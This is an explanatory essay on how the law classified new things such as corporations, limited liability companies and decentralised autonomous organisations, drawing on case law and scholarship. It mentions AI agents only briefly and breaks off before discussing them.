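# How regulators classified corporations, genetically modified organisms, cryptocurrencies and gig workers, and what this suggests for AI agents

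## What does it mean to classify something in law, and why do people fight over it?

Legal classification is the sorting of things, people and relationships into legal categories, such as "person", "product", "security" or "employee", that each carry a fixed set of rules. Most of this sorting causes no argument. A new model of car, for example, is plainly a vehicle. Arguments start when something appears that nobody had in mind when the categories were written. A classification dispute is a disagreement over which legal category, if any, a thing or relationship belongs to. Corporations, genetically modified organisms, cryptocurrencies and gig workers (people who take jobs one at a time, usually through an app) have each caused long disputes of this kind. AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal with little human supervision) have begun to cause another.

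In the United States, the law treats a rider who delivers restaurant meals for an app company differently depending on whether the rider is an employee or an independent contractor, even if the work is the same. If the rider is an employee, the company must pay at least the minimum wage, withhold income tax, pay a share of the payroll taxes and, in most states, carry insurance that covers injuries at work regardless of fault. In return for that cover, the employee usually gives up the right to sue the company over an injury. A pedestrian whom the rider knocks down can generally claim against the company as well. If the rider is an independent contractor, a person in business on their own account, the company has almost none of these obligations. It owes no minimum wage, the rider pays all of the payroll taxes and bears the cost of an injury unless someone else was to blame, and the pedestrian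 can usually claim only against the rider.

Because so much money depends on the classification, most of the people arguing about it have a stake in the outcome. The law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) note in *Structuring Techlaw* that labour advocates compare gig workers to employees, while the industry compares them to independent contractors. Nineteenth-century railways also argued for classifications that favoured them. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, a survey of the legal problems that technical change creates, Bennett Moses (2007) describes an Illinois case over animals injured on a railway line. The state's supreme court held that the line was a public thoroughfare, like a highway, which supported the argument that the railway had no duty to its neighbours to fence it. The railway won that case, and the railway also won a later case in which the classification was decided the other way.

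Companies sometimes want a legal category of their own. Ride-hailing firms such as Uber pressed for new regulation, by which they meant regulation "in a manner that is to their advantage", as Leenes (2026) remarks in *Regulating the new*. Crootof and Ard recount that in 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a regime for "transportation network companies" with fewer obligations than taxi firms had. By 2018 almost every US state had a ride-hailing statute.

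### Who decides

A court classifies something when a dispute between two parties depends on its category, and the court cannot refuse to decide because no rule covers the case. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he needed a law about churns to decide a case about a butter churn, and could find none. But a court has to wait for somebody to sue, and it mostly works with existing categories.

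An agency interprets the statutes it administers, and can publish its view before anyone has sued. Bennett Moses argues that an agency with technical experts can also repair an outdated rule faster than a legislature can. Part of her argument relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so an American agency's opinion on what an unclear category covers now carries less weight than it did when she wrote. An agency also cannot settle a conflict with another agency, which matters when something new resembles several regulated things at once, as cryptocurrencies do.

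Legislatures write the categories or authorize an agency to write them by regulation. They can also override a court's or an agency's reading of a statute if a majority agrees. Courts and legislatures made most of the decisions about how to classify corporations. Agencies have had a far larger role in the disputes over genetically modified organisms and cryptocurrencies.

### Four outcomes and three clocks

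The simplest way to end a classification dispute is *stretching*, which means applying an existing category to something its authors did not have in mind. In 2014 the US Supreme Court decided whether the company Aereo infringed copyright by renting out small antennas that sent broadcast television to subscribers over the internet. Aereo compared its service to a home antenna and a video recorder, both lawful. The majority compared it to cable television and ruled against Aereo. The dissenting judges thought Aereo was more like a copy shop that hands its customers a library card.

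A *new category* is a class that a statute or regulation creates for the new thing, with its own rules, such as California's transportation network company. An *intermediate category* is a new category placed between two old ones, with some of the rules of each. For example, an intermediate status for workers would be one that gave them a minimum wage but no protection against dismissal.

The remaining outcome is *purpose-by-purpose classification*, which treats the same thing as a member of a category under one law and not under another. Software shows why this can make sense. Bennett Moses lists the separate questions that lawyers had to ask about whether software was a good or a service under sales law, whether it was property that could be stolen, and whether it was tangible for tax. When a faulty medical program injured a patient, they also had to ask whether it was a product or a service,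 because the court had to choose between strict liability and negligence. The answers need not match, because a sales tax and a theft statute serve different purposes.

Stretching can also happen without anyone choosing it, because judges and officials apply the rules they have when lawmakers do nothing. A count of statutes would miss this inaction, but Crootof and Ard suggest in their coursebook *Technology Law* that it may look like the most common response.

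How long classification takes depends on what counts as the end. *Settlement time* is therefore three separate counts of years, from a thing's first practical use to the first official position, to the first binding decision, and to a lasting rule. An official position may be only agency guidance, which can come early and bind nobody. The parties must obey a binding decision, such as a judgment, but a higher court or a legislature may undo it.

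*Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee dispute between a divorced couple over their frozen embryos, shows how far apart the three dates can be. The trial judge held that human life begins at conception and awarded the embryos to the wife, as if deciding the custody of children. The appeal court ordered joint control. The state's supreme court then held that the embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the two parties' interests. Anyone who treated the first judgment as final would have recorded a quick settlement and the wrong classification. The date of a lasting rule is the least certain of the three, because it can be identified only in hindsight.

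### Why new things unsettle old categories

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four types. One type arises when a new activity needs special laws because it brings dangers or benefits that no existing rule addresses. Railways needed such laws because they were physically hazardous and concentrated economic power.

Uncertainty is the problem most closely related to classification. A new thing may fit no category well, or it may fit several whose rules had never applied to the same thing before. A railway company, for example, was at once a landowner, a common carrier and the operator of a dangerous machine. An existing category may also become ambiguous. Until in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" was clear. Afterwards, "the mother" could mean either the woman who bore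 the child or the woman who provided the egg.

Her next type covers rules whose scope is clear enough but produces poor results because it is too broad or too narrow. American courts admitted business records as evidence only if they were the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers routinely overwrite their entries, so the rule excluded good records, and many courts changed it.

Finally, a rule may become obsolete when the facts behind it change. A California statute of 1872 treated the child of a wife living with her husband as indisputably legitimate unless he was impotent. That made some sense when nobody could test paternity. Blood tests had served as evidence in paternity suits since the 1930s, but California did not let them rebut the presumption of legitimacy until 1980.

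Strictly speaking, only the uncertainty is a classification dispute. But the other problems can lead to such disputes, because a party who dislikes the result of a clear rule has an incentive to argue that the category never covered the new thing.

Better drafting would not end these disputes. Bennett Moses borrows an idea from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that however carefully someone words a sentence, a case can still arise that the wording does not settle. This differs from ordinary vagueness, which a legislator can reduce in advance, for example by saying whether a ban on "vehicles" in a park covers bicycles. A legislator in 1800 had no reason to say whether a child's mother was the woman who provided the egg or the woman who gave birth, because they were always the same person.

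### Extending old law or writing new law

A law professor, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, asks students to imagine a world with one set of rules for houses and another for boats, in which somebody invents the houseboat. Crootof and Ard use the example to show that the same object can prompt two different complaints about the law. One is that both sets of rules apply and conflict. This is an overlap, and the natural remedy is to decide which existing rules should govern. The other is that a floating home raises problems neither set was written for. This is a gap, and it calls for new law. The features of a houseboat don't settle which complaint is right, and people choose the one that supports the outcome they want. Gig workers can likewise be described as a hard case of employee or contractor, or as a kind of worker that no existing law squarely covers.

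Crootof and Ard also insist on separating how a law applies from whether the result is good. Experts on the law of war once concluded that an operation against civilian data would not be an attack on a civilian "object", because data are neither visible nor tangible. That reading is defensible as a definition, but it is terrible protection for civilians, because an army that may not destroy a bank branch may still wipe out the bank's records.

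Lawyers and judges overwhelmingly prefer to extend old law. It is already in place when a dispute arises, and past decisions tell people roughly what to expect. It also lets judges agree on a result even when they disagree about first principles. This approach has a decent record. Leenes points out that contract law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs, have adapted to major social changes since Roman times, and asks why each new technology should need its own rules.

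Classifying by comparison causes trouble when the comparison is bad. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 held submarines to the same rules as surface warships, which had to make sure an enemy merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it. A submarine has no room to take them aboard and cannot safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it still technically binds the states that accepted it.

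An early comparison can stay in force after its faults are plain, which Crootof and Ard call *analogical entrenchment*. They attribute this to two causes: people value a settled rule even when it is a poor one, and the choice of category affects how the technology develops by rewarding some uses and discouraging others. The risk is greatest before anyone knows what the technology will mainly be used for. They advise anyone who relies on an analogy to give reasons for it and keep re-examining it.

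The submarine example may overstate how firmly legal analogies stick, because the rule was entrenched partly by being in a multilateral treaty, which is extremely hard to amend. A court can more easily find that a new case differs from the last one. But analogies can also stick where the law is easier to change. Disability advocates in the United States won better access to websites by arguing that a website is a "place" of public accommodation. Crootof and Ard report the criticism that this focus on sites drew attention away from the rest of the internet's infrastructure, where inaccessible practices took hold.

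Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) take a more relaxed view in *Detecting Disruption*. They argue that if the law's classifications are broad, innovation will not require lawmakers to redraw them or add new ones. They allow for exceptions, and think a real disruption is harder to notice than to respond to. Computer programs were disruptive but could escape notice, and cryptoassets may not be disruptive at all, despite all the talk about them.

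Bennett Moses uses car safety to show the drawback of broadly drawn laws. A law requiring every car to have anti-lock brakes would be clear but would shut out any better braking system. A law requiring cars to stop within a set distance on a wet road would be fairer, but would still miss a car that avoids collisions in some other way. A law requiring everyone to act to preserve human life would never become obsolete, but it would be too general for an engineer to design a car from. Broad categories last longer partly because they leave the hard decisions to whoever applies them, which moves the dispute over classification from the legislature to the courts.

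A new law can be written to fit the thing it governs. Motorcycles, cars and tractors pose different dangers, so separate rules for each will usually work better than one rule for everything with an engine. Precise rules also let people know in advance what they may do, which matters most where the penalty is prison. But precise rules become outdated. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time was done on tape. Copying later moved to the internet, which the Act did not cover.

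Some scholars see the short life of such laws as an advantage, because lawmakers who know little about a new thing do less lasting harm with a rule that soon stops mattering. This is true only if the legislature revisits the subject. New York, for example, still has a law requiring passenger lifts to have a seat for the operator.

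## How did corporations come to count as legal persons?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, such as owning property and being sued. Corporations have always had some of it. The historians Lamoreaux and Novak, in their *Introduction* to a collection on American corporations, point out that the whole reason for forming one was to let a group of people hold property and go to court under a single name. If a college owned its land as a corporation, nobody had to transfer the land each time a trustee died. Most of the disputes were about which other rules written for human beings also covered corporations.

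Until the nineteenth century, forming a corporation generally required a charter granted individually by the Crown or a legislature. Dartmouth College in New Hampshire had a royal charter of 1769. Its trustees were allies of the Federalist Party. *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, a set of teaching notes by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes how the rival Jeffersonians set out to control the college after winning the state elections of 1816. They passed laws that put it under a new board of overseers appointed by the governor. The old trustees sued William Woodward, a college officer who had sided with the state, to recover the college's record books.

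The US Supreme Court ruled for the trustees in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), by five votes to one. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. He also held that the college was a private corporation, because an educational or charitable purpose does not by itself make a corporation public. Justice Joseph Story noted in a separate opinion, however, that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it, and states soon did this routinely.

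Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties its charter gives it or its existence requires. Lawyers have quoted the passage ever since. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) criticises corporate law scholars for treating it as a talisman. The criticism seems fair, because the trustees won on the grounds that the charter was a contract and the college was private, and neither point follows from calling a corporation an artificial being.

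### Is a corporation a citizen?

The US Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, even when only state law is at issue. This was meant to protect outsiders from state judges and juries who might favour local people. Congress gave the federal courts this power in the Judiciary Act of 1789, but neither the Act nor the Constitution specified whether a corporation could be a "citizen". In 1806 the Supreme Court narrowed this power by holding that no plaintiff could be a citizen of the same state as any defendant.

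Three years later the Court had to decide about corporations. Georgia had tried to tax the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, and when the bank did not pay, two men acting for the state took two boxes of silver worth $2,004 from the building. The bank sued in federal court, stating that its members were citizens of Pennsylvania. Justice William Johnson heard the case in the lower court and dismissed it. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*, he held that the personal citizenship of the bank's officials did not matter because the corporation had absorbed their separate identities.

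Marshall reversed this decision in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809). He first rejected the bank's simplest argument, that its charter allowed it to "sue and be sued" in any court of record. He reasoned that every charter contained such words, and that they only let a corporation appear in a court that already had power over the case.

Marshall agreed with Johnson that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen". But he thought a court could look through the corporate name to the people using it. They were as exposed to local prejudice as any other outsiders, so the purpose of the rule covered them. English judges had already counted corporations as "inhabitants" of a place when a tax for bridges or poor relief required it. In a case about the City of London, they had also looked past the corporate name to the individual members to decide whether a court had jurisdiction. Marshall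 admitted that the tax cases better supported treating the corporation itself as a citizen than looking at its members.

His solution worked for a company with a few shareholders in one state. But under the rule of 1806, one shareholder from the opponent's state was enough to keep a case out of federal court, and railways were soon selling shares all over the country. The rule was tested when Thomas Letson of New York sued a South Carolina railway for breaking a construction contract, and a jury awarded him $18,140.23. The railway objected that the federal court should never have heard the case. Two of its shareholders lived in North Carolina, another was the state of South Carolina, and two more were corporations with shareholders of their own in New York.

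In *Louisville Railroad Co. v. Letson* (1844), the Supreme Court ruled against the railway and held that, for the purposes of suing and being sued, a corporation was itself "capable of being treated as a citizen" of the state that created it and where it did business. Justice James Wayne could have ruled on the narrower ground that it was enough for some of the members to be citizens of South Carolina. To support the broader holding, he quoted the "artificial being" passage from *Dartmouth College*, although Marshall had used almost the same words in *Deveaux* to explain why a corporation could not be a citizen.

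Wayne wrote that *Deveaux* had never satisfied the bar and that Marshall, who had since died, had come to regret it. The political scientist Christopher Wolfe found confirmation of Marshall's regret in a private letter from Justice Story, which the Federal Judicial Center reprints in its history of *Letson* (2020). Wayne also observed that nobody's property rights depended on the old rule, which made it easier to abandon.

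The Court soon changed its reasoning for the new rule but kept the result. In *Marshall v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad Company*, from the Court's 1853 term, a lobbyist sued a railway for a $50,000 fee that it had promised him if the Virginia legislature passed a certain law. Justice Robert Grier conceded that an artificial entity logically could not be a citizen, but he refused to let "a syllogism, or rather sophism" deprive people who dealt with companies of their right to a federal court. Lawyers had also relied on *Letson* for ten years, and overturning it would have undone many judgments. Grier returned to looking at the corporation's shareholders, but he presumed that they were all citizens of the state that had chartered it, wherever they actually lived. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ohio and Mississippi Railroad v. Wheeler* (1861) that nobody could offer evidence against this presumption.

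The railway in *Letson* had tried to stay out of federal court, but after the Civil War corporate defendants usually wanted to get in. According to the Federal Judicial Center, they moved cases to federal courts whenever they could because those courts had turned out to be friendlier to them. Some states tried to stop this by declaring that any company doing business locally was a local citizen. The Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 1896, so a company could do nearly all its business in one state without being a citizen of it.

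Congress wrote its own rule on 25 July 1958, 149 years after *Deveaux* and 169 years after the Judiciary Act. A corporation became a citizen both of the state that incorporated it and of the state where it mainly did business. This reduced the number of corporate cases in federal court, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Removal in Diversity Cases Limited*. Under the rule, which is still the law, a company incorporated in Delaware and run from Texas can no longer use its Delaware citizenship to take a dispute with a Texan to federal court.

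Congress mentioned only corporations, so *Deveaux* still governs other entities. In *Americold Realty Trust v. ConAgra Foods* (2016), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a Maryland property trust had the citizenship of all its shareholders, although Maryland law treated it as a separate entity that could sue in its own name. Courts apply the same test to limited liability companies, which did not exist in any state in 1958. Courts also still apply the statute's rule for corporations, but Mark Moller and Lawrence Solum argued in a 2020 article, summarised in a Georgetown Law research guide, that the rule is invalid because only human beings were citizens in the original sense of the Constitution.

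### Different answers under different laws

Corporations counted as citizens under one part of the Constitution but not under Article IV, which requires each state to give citizens of other states the same "privileges and immunities" as its own. Virginia required insurance companies from other states to obtain a licence and deposit bonds worth $30,000 to $50,000 before doing business. It convicted Samuel Paul of selling policies for New York insurers without a licence. Paul argued that the insurers were citizens of New York, so Virginia had to treat them as it treated its own citizens.

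The Supreme Court disagreed in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). Justice Stephen Field wrote that only natural persons were citizens for this purpose. He reasoned that a charter gave its holders privileges that ordinary citizens did not have, and that if other states had to honour those privileges, one generous legislature could set the terms of business for the whole country. Field also held that insurance was not commerce. The Court abandoned that view in 1944, but his ruling on citizenship is still good law.

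The best-known case on corporate personhood, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), decided much less than its reputation suggests. California let most landowners, but not railways, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The railway argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told them that the justices did not wish to hear argument on whether the amendment covered corporations, because they all thought it did.

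The Court then decided the case on another ground. State officials had included the railway's fences in their valuation without authority, which made the tax invalid under state law. The court reporter, Bancroft Davis, asked Waite whether to record the opening remark, and Waite left it to him. Davis put it in the headnote, a summary that is printed above the opinion and has no legal force. The headnote is good evidence of what the justices believed, but it contains no reasoning. Two years later, the Court stated the rule in its opinion in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, and it went on to treat the rule as settled.

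Even within the Fourteenth Amendment, "person" does not always include a corporation. The amendment also divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states according to the number of "persons" in each, and that count does not include corporations.

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court gave corporations one of the constitutional protections that people have but denied them another. A grand jury investigating antitrust offences had ordered Edwin Hale, a company officer, to hand over a mass of the company's papers. The Court held that a corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so it cannot refuse to produce papers on the ground that they would show its guilt. It reasoned that a state creates corporations and gives them special powers, so it may inspect their books to see whether they have abused those powers. But the Court also held that the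 Fourth Amendment protects corporations against unreasonable searches, and that this demand was unreasonable because it was far too broad.

### Whose intent counts as the company's?

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and lawyers long doubted that a corporation could have one. The Supreme Court addressed this doubt in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Two managers in charge of the railway's freight rates had paid secret rebates to a sugar company, which was a federal crime. The trial court had convicted one of the managers and fined the railway.

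The Court used a method called *attribution*. If a prosecutor shows that an employee committed the forbidden act, with the required state of mind, while doing the company's work, the law treats both the act and the state of mind as the company's. Courts had long done this in civil cases, making employers pay for harm that employees caused on the job. Congress had also expressly provided for it in the rebate statute.

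The railway objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders and that its directors had never authorised a crime. Justice William Day replied that corporations now carried on most interstate business, and that Congress could not effectively stop the offence if only individual employees could commit it. Later American courts have generally also required that the employee meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. They have upheld convictions of companies whose employees were disobeying instructions.

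English judges were more cautious, and generally attributed a state of mind to a company only if it belonged to someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords cleared the supermarket chain over a misleading price because the branch manager at fault was too junior. This test favours large companies, where senior people are far from the daily work. In 2023, Parliament widened it to cover economic crimes by senior managers. Both systems treat a company as a person that can commit crimes, but they differ in how many of its employees can make it guilty.

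A century after the rebate case, AT&T argued that its legal personhood gave it a right to privacy. It had given documents to the Federal Communications Commission during an investigation, and a trade association of its competitors requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts law enforcement records from disclosure if their release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". Since the law defined "person" to include corporations, AT&T reasoned that "personal" must include them too.

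An appeal court agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument without dissent in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that adjectives often differ in meaning from their related nouns, as "corny" does from "corn". He said people do not describe a company's affairs as "personal", and he saw no sign that Congress had used the word in an unusual way.

### From charters to registration

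While judges argued over which rights corporations had, legislatures made corporations much easier to form. Granting each charter individually took up legislators' time and gave applicants a reason to bribe them. In 1811 New York let manufacturers incorporate by filing a certificate, though it capped their capital at $100,000 and their life at 20 years. Connecticut opened incorporation to almost any lawful business in 1837. From the 1840s, many states restricted individual charters in their constitutions.

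Britain followed with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which let companies incorporate by registering. A registered company was a legal person with its own property, but if it could not pay its debts, its creditors could pursue the shareholders for the rest. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 let companies with at least 25 shareholders obtain limited liability, which meant that shareholders could lose no more than they had put in. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1856 replaced that law and reduced the minimum to seven shareholders.

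English companies could be legal persons for eleven years before their shareholders could have limited liability. The gap lasted much longer in California, where until 1931 shareholders were liable for a corporation's debts in proportion to their holdings. Legal personhood makes limited liability easier to arrange because it separates the company's debts from everyone else's, but a legislature can grant one without the other.

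The House of Lords considered how far a company was legally separate from its shareholders in *Salomon v. A. Salomon and Co. Ltd* (1897). Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of his children held one each, giving it the seven members the law required. As part of the price, the company gave Salomon £10,000 of secured debt, which had to be repaid before its debts to ordinary suppliers. The company failed within about a year and could not pay everyone it owed.

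The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name, so Salomon should pay its debts. Two lower courts agreed that he was liable. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them, because Parliament had required seven shareholders but had not required them to be independent of each other. Lord Macnaghten said the company was "at law a different person altogether" from the people who formed it. Parliament had intended its new category for sizeable groups of investors, but the ruling made it available to a man and his family.

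### Three theories of the corporation, and Dewey's objection

Lawyers have mostly defended their views on corporate personhood with one of three theories. On the *grant* theory, the state creates a corporation, which has only the rights that the state gives it. On the *group* theory, a corporation is people acting under a shared name, so it should have whatever rights they have. On the *real entity* theory, an organised group is a being with a will of its own, and the law recognises this being but does not create it. The German jurist Otto von Gierke developed the real entity theory, and the English historian Frederic Maitland made it known in Britain and America.

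The American philosopher John Dewey thought the whole argument was a mistake. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), he contended that "person" in law "signifies what law makes it signify". On this view, a legal person is anything that bears rights and duties, and calling it a person tells us nothing more about it. He compared the word to "dry" as a description of wine, since nobody expects a dry wine to share the properties of dry solids.

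One could object that if personhood requires no special nature, even a tree or a molecule could be a legal person. Dewey replied that we should define things by their effects. Giving a tree or a molecule rights and duties would not change how it behaves, but people and corporations act differently depending on which rights and duties they have, so assigning them has an effect. Whether we then call both people and corporations "persons" is a question about words.

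Dewey argued that the theories began as weapons in religious and political conflicts. He traced the idea that a corporation is a fiction to Pope Innocent IV in the thirteenth century. Churchmen argued that a cathedral chapter could not be excommunicated as a group, because it had neither a body nor a will, so every member had to be punished. The grant theory came from national states that wanted to subdue guilds, communes and religious congregations.

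Later, people who wanted to make trade unions pay damages insisted that a union was a real person, and so did people who wanted to protect unions from outside control. The grant theory did not necessarily restrict corporations, since a legislature can grant very broad powers. Dewey concluded that each theory had served opposite ends, and that lawyers should settle specific disputes by looking at the facts and interests involved.

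The cases on citizenship support him. Judges cited a corporation's status as an "artificial being" as a reason to deny that it was a citizen in 1809 and as a reason to call it one in 1844. Ten years later, Grier replaced the grant theory with the group theory and reached the same result. Field used the grant theory in *Paul* to deny corporations the rights of citizens, but in *Pembina* he called them associations of individuals and gave them the rights of persons. *Hale v. Henkel* uses one theory for one amendment and the other theory for the other. Knowing only which theory a judge held would have been a poor way to predict these rulings.

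But theories do seem to have affected how long some changes took. The belief that a corporation has no mind helped keep companies out of the criminal courts until well into the nineteenth century, and the railway was still relying on it in 1909. Dewey himself cited Gerard Henderson, who found that the grant theory had hindered companies operating outside their home states. He also noticed that early corporations were few and often held monopolies, and that people remained suspicious of corporations after those conditions had changed. This resembles the analogical entrenchment that Crootof and Ard describe.

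The law professor Daniel Greenwood, whose 2017 critique the Federal Judicial Center also reprints, thinks the Court wanted to give corporate elites special access to federal courts and chose whichever theory allowed it. His account fits the decades after the Civil War, when railways used their citizenship to escape state courts. It fits *Letson* less well, since the railway in that case tried to leave federal court and lost. The companies or their agents also lost in *Paul*, *New York Central* and *AT&T*, and on the Fifth Amendment point in *Hale*.

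A better explanation is that judges usually asked what a rule was for and whether it would still work if it left out corporations. A rule protecting outsiders from biased local courts had to cover companies, because they could be outsiders too and people had to be able to sue them. A ban on railway rebates would have failed if railway companies could not be held liable for breaking it. Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (2025), a study of legal status for AI, similarly finds that lawmakers often recognised new legal persons because of the practical needs of governance, more than because of moral agency. Purpose is still an imperfect guide, because judges can disagree about what a rule is for. The justices in *Hale* could have held that the need to inspect a company's books overrode its protection against broad searches as well, and Dewey's method would not have shown that they were wrong.

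## How did the limited liability company and software-run organisations get a legal status?

In the 1970s, an American business that wanted limited liability for all its owners generally had to become a corporation, which usually meant a heavier tax bill. A corporation pays tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. A partnership pays no income tax. Instead, its partners pay tax on their shares of the profit and can often deduct their shares of a loss, but at least one partner must be personally liable for the partnership's debts. The limited liability company (LLC) was meant to combine a corporation's protection with a partnership's tax treatment. It needed both state and federal cooperation, because states create business organisations and the federal government taxes them.

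### A statute for one oil company

In *The Story of LLCs*, Hamill, a law professor who worked on LLCs at the federal tax authority in the early 1990s, traces the form to Hamilton Brothers Oil Company of Denver. Oil exploration often loses money for years before it earns any, so investors wanted to be able to deduct the losses. The company had been using foreign business forms, especially the Panamanian *limitada*, that offered limited liability but qualified as partnerships for American tax. By the early 1970s, foreign rules on capital and participation had made these forms unsuitable, and concern was growing that American courts would not respect their limited liability.

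The company could have used a limited partnership and made a corporation the one partner liable for the debts. Its adviser Frank Burke designed a new kind of organisation instead. Bills to create it failed in Alaska in 1975 and 1976, apparently for unrelated political reasons. Supporters then took the same text to Wyoming, which enacted it without difficulty on 4 March 1977.

Wyoming could grant limited liability but could not decide how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would tax the new companies. The IRS took more than three years to confirm that it would tax a Wyoming LLC as a partnership, and it did so in a private letter, which other taxpayers cannot rely on. At about the same time, it proposed to tax every organisation that offered limited liability as a corporation. It withdrew this proposal in 1983 after fierce criticism, mostly from bar associations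 and large law firms whose clients had other kinds of business to protect.

Fewer than 100 businesses formed LLCs in the first decade, and only Florida copied the statute. By the time the IRS gave a public answer in 1988, the market for large independent oil ventures had disappeared, so the people who invented the LLC never got to use it.

### The four-factor test

The IRS classified unincorporated businesses using a test it had adopted in 1960 to make it harder for them to count as corporations. Professionals such as doctors had been trying to have their practices classified that way because only organisations taxed as corporations could use certain favourable pension rules. Earlier IRS rules had treated limited liability as a sign that corporate tax should apply. The new test made it only one of four factors, and in 1976 the US Tax Court held in *Larson v. Commissioner* that all four had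 equal weight.

An unincorporated business paid tax as a corporation only if it had at least three of the four corporate characteristics. In *Rev. Rul. 88-76* (1988), the IRS applied this test to a Wyoming LLC that owned and ran real estate. The LLC had 25 members, three of whom managed it.

| Corporate characteristic | When a business has it | Does M have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of life | The business does not dissolve when a member dies, goes bankrupt or leaves | No. M dissolves unless all the remaining members agree to continue |
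| Central management | A group smaller than the whole membership has continuing, exclusive power to run the business | Yes. Three members manage M |
| Limited liability | No member is personally liable for the debts | Yes. Wyoming law protects all the members and managers |
| Free transfer of interests | Members can pass on their full membership without the others' consent | No. A buyer gets a share of the profits, but needs everyone's consent to become a member |

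M had two of the four characteristics, so the IRS classified it as a partnership. If members had been free to sell their full membership, M would have had three characteristics and paid tax as a corporation, even with the same buildings, managers and protection from creditors. The classification depended on clauses a lawyer could write into a statute or an agreement.

### From a test to a choice

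The ruling came out on 2 September 1988, but other states were slow to respond. Colorado and Kansas passed LLC statutes in 1990. Eight states had them by the end of 1991, 36 by the end of 1993, and all fifty by the end of 1996. Hamill cites tax statistics showing that 17,000 LLCs filed returns for 1993, 119,000 for 1995 and 809,000 for 2001.

The ruling probably does not explain all this growth. Hamill points out that until the Tax Reform Act of 1986, a profitable business usually paid less tax as a corporation than as a partnership, so the LLC appealed mainly to ventures that expected early losses. Changes in tax rates made partnership treatment attractive to many more firms shortly before the IRS allowed it for LLCs. Still, few of those firms would have chosen an LLC without knowing how the IRS would tax it.

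The early statutes also worked poorly for businesses with hundreds of investors, though they suited small firms and joint ventures. To be sure of passing the test, Wyoming required unanimous consent for any full transfer of membership and for continuing the business after a member left, and the members could not agree otherwise. Two lawyers, Barbara Spudis and Bob Keatinge, led American Bar Association committees that pressed the IRS for the looser standards it already applied to limited partnerships. The IRS largely agreed in December 1994.

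By then the test did little to separate partnerships from corporations. When the IRS proposed to abolish it in *Simplification of Entity Classification Rules* (1996), it acknowledged that a business could generally obtain partnership treatment while being "virtually indistinguishable from a corporation", provided the public could not trade its shares. The test still took both businesses and the IRS a lot of work. Since 1988 the IRS had issued seventeen rulings on individual states' LLC laws and numerous private letter rulings. Small firms that could not afford the right advice might miss out on the tax treatment that larger firms obtained by careful drafting.

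A stricter test might have kept more businesses in the corporate tax system, but the IRS had tried one in 1980 and backed down. Congress had protected part of the corporate tax in 1987 by requiring most publicly traded partnerships to pay tax as corporations. Many of the remaining firms could already get the tax treatment they wanted, so letting them choose cost the government less than it might seem.

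The final version of the rules took effect on 1 January 1997. An unincorporated American business with two or more members is taxed as a partnership unless it files a form choosing to be taxed as a corporation. If an unincorporated business has only one owner, the IRS ignores the business and taxes the owner directly, unless the business makes the same choice. A business that changes its category generally cannot change it again for five years. Ordinary corporations, insurance companies and banks with federal deposit insurance cannot choose to be taxed as partnerships.

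The choice affects only federal tax. The IRS can treat a one-person LLC as part of its owner, even though the LLC is still a separate legal person that shields the owner from creditors. The law thus classifies the same business differently for different purposes and, unusually, lets the business choose its own category for one of them.

Hamill argues that the limited liability company (LLC) would never have succeeded if Congress had needed to approve it, because it looked like a new way to avoid corporate tax. Nobody can test that claim, but her account shows how much easier it was to persuade one state. Wyoming created the LLC as a new category in 1977, and the IRS then extended an existing category, the partnership, to cover it.

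### Organisations that registered with nobody

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are groups that make decisions and manage money through software on a blockchain, a shared public record that many computers maintain. Members usually hold tokens that carry votes. They can propose changes to the software or ways to spend shared funds, and a proposal takes effect if it gets enough votes. Many DAOs never registered as any kind of company, so when people sued them, American courts had to look for a category that does not require registration.

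One such category is the general partnership. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a creditor can pursue whichever partner has the most money. Another is the unincorporated association, which is broader and covers people who act together for a common purpose without forming a corporation.

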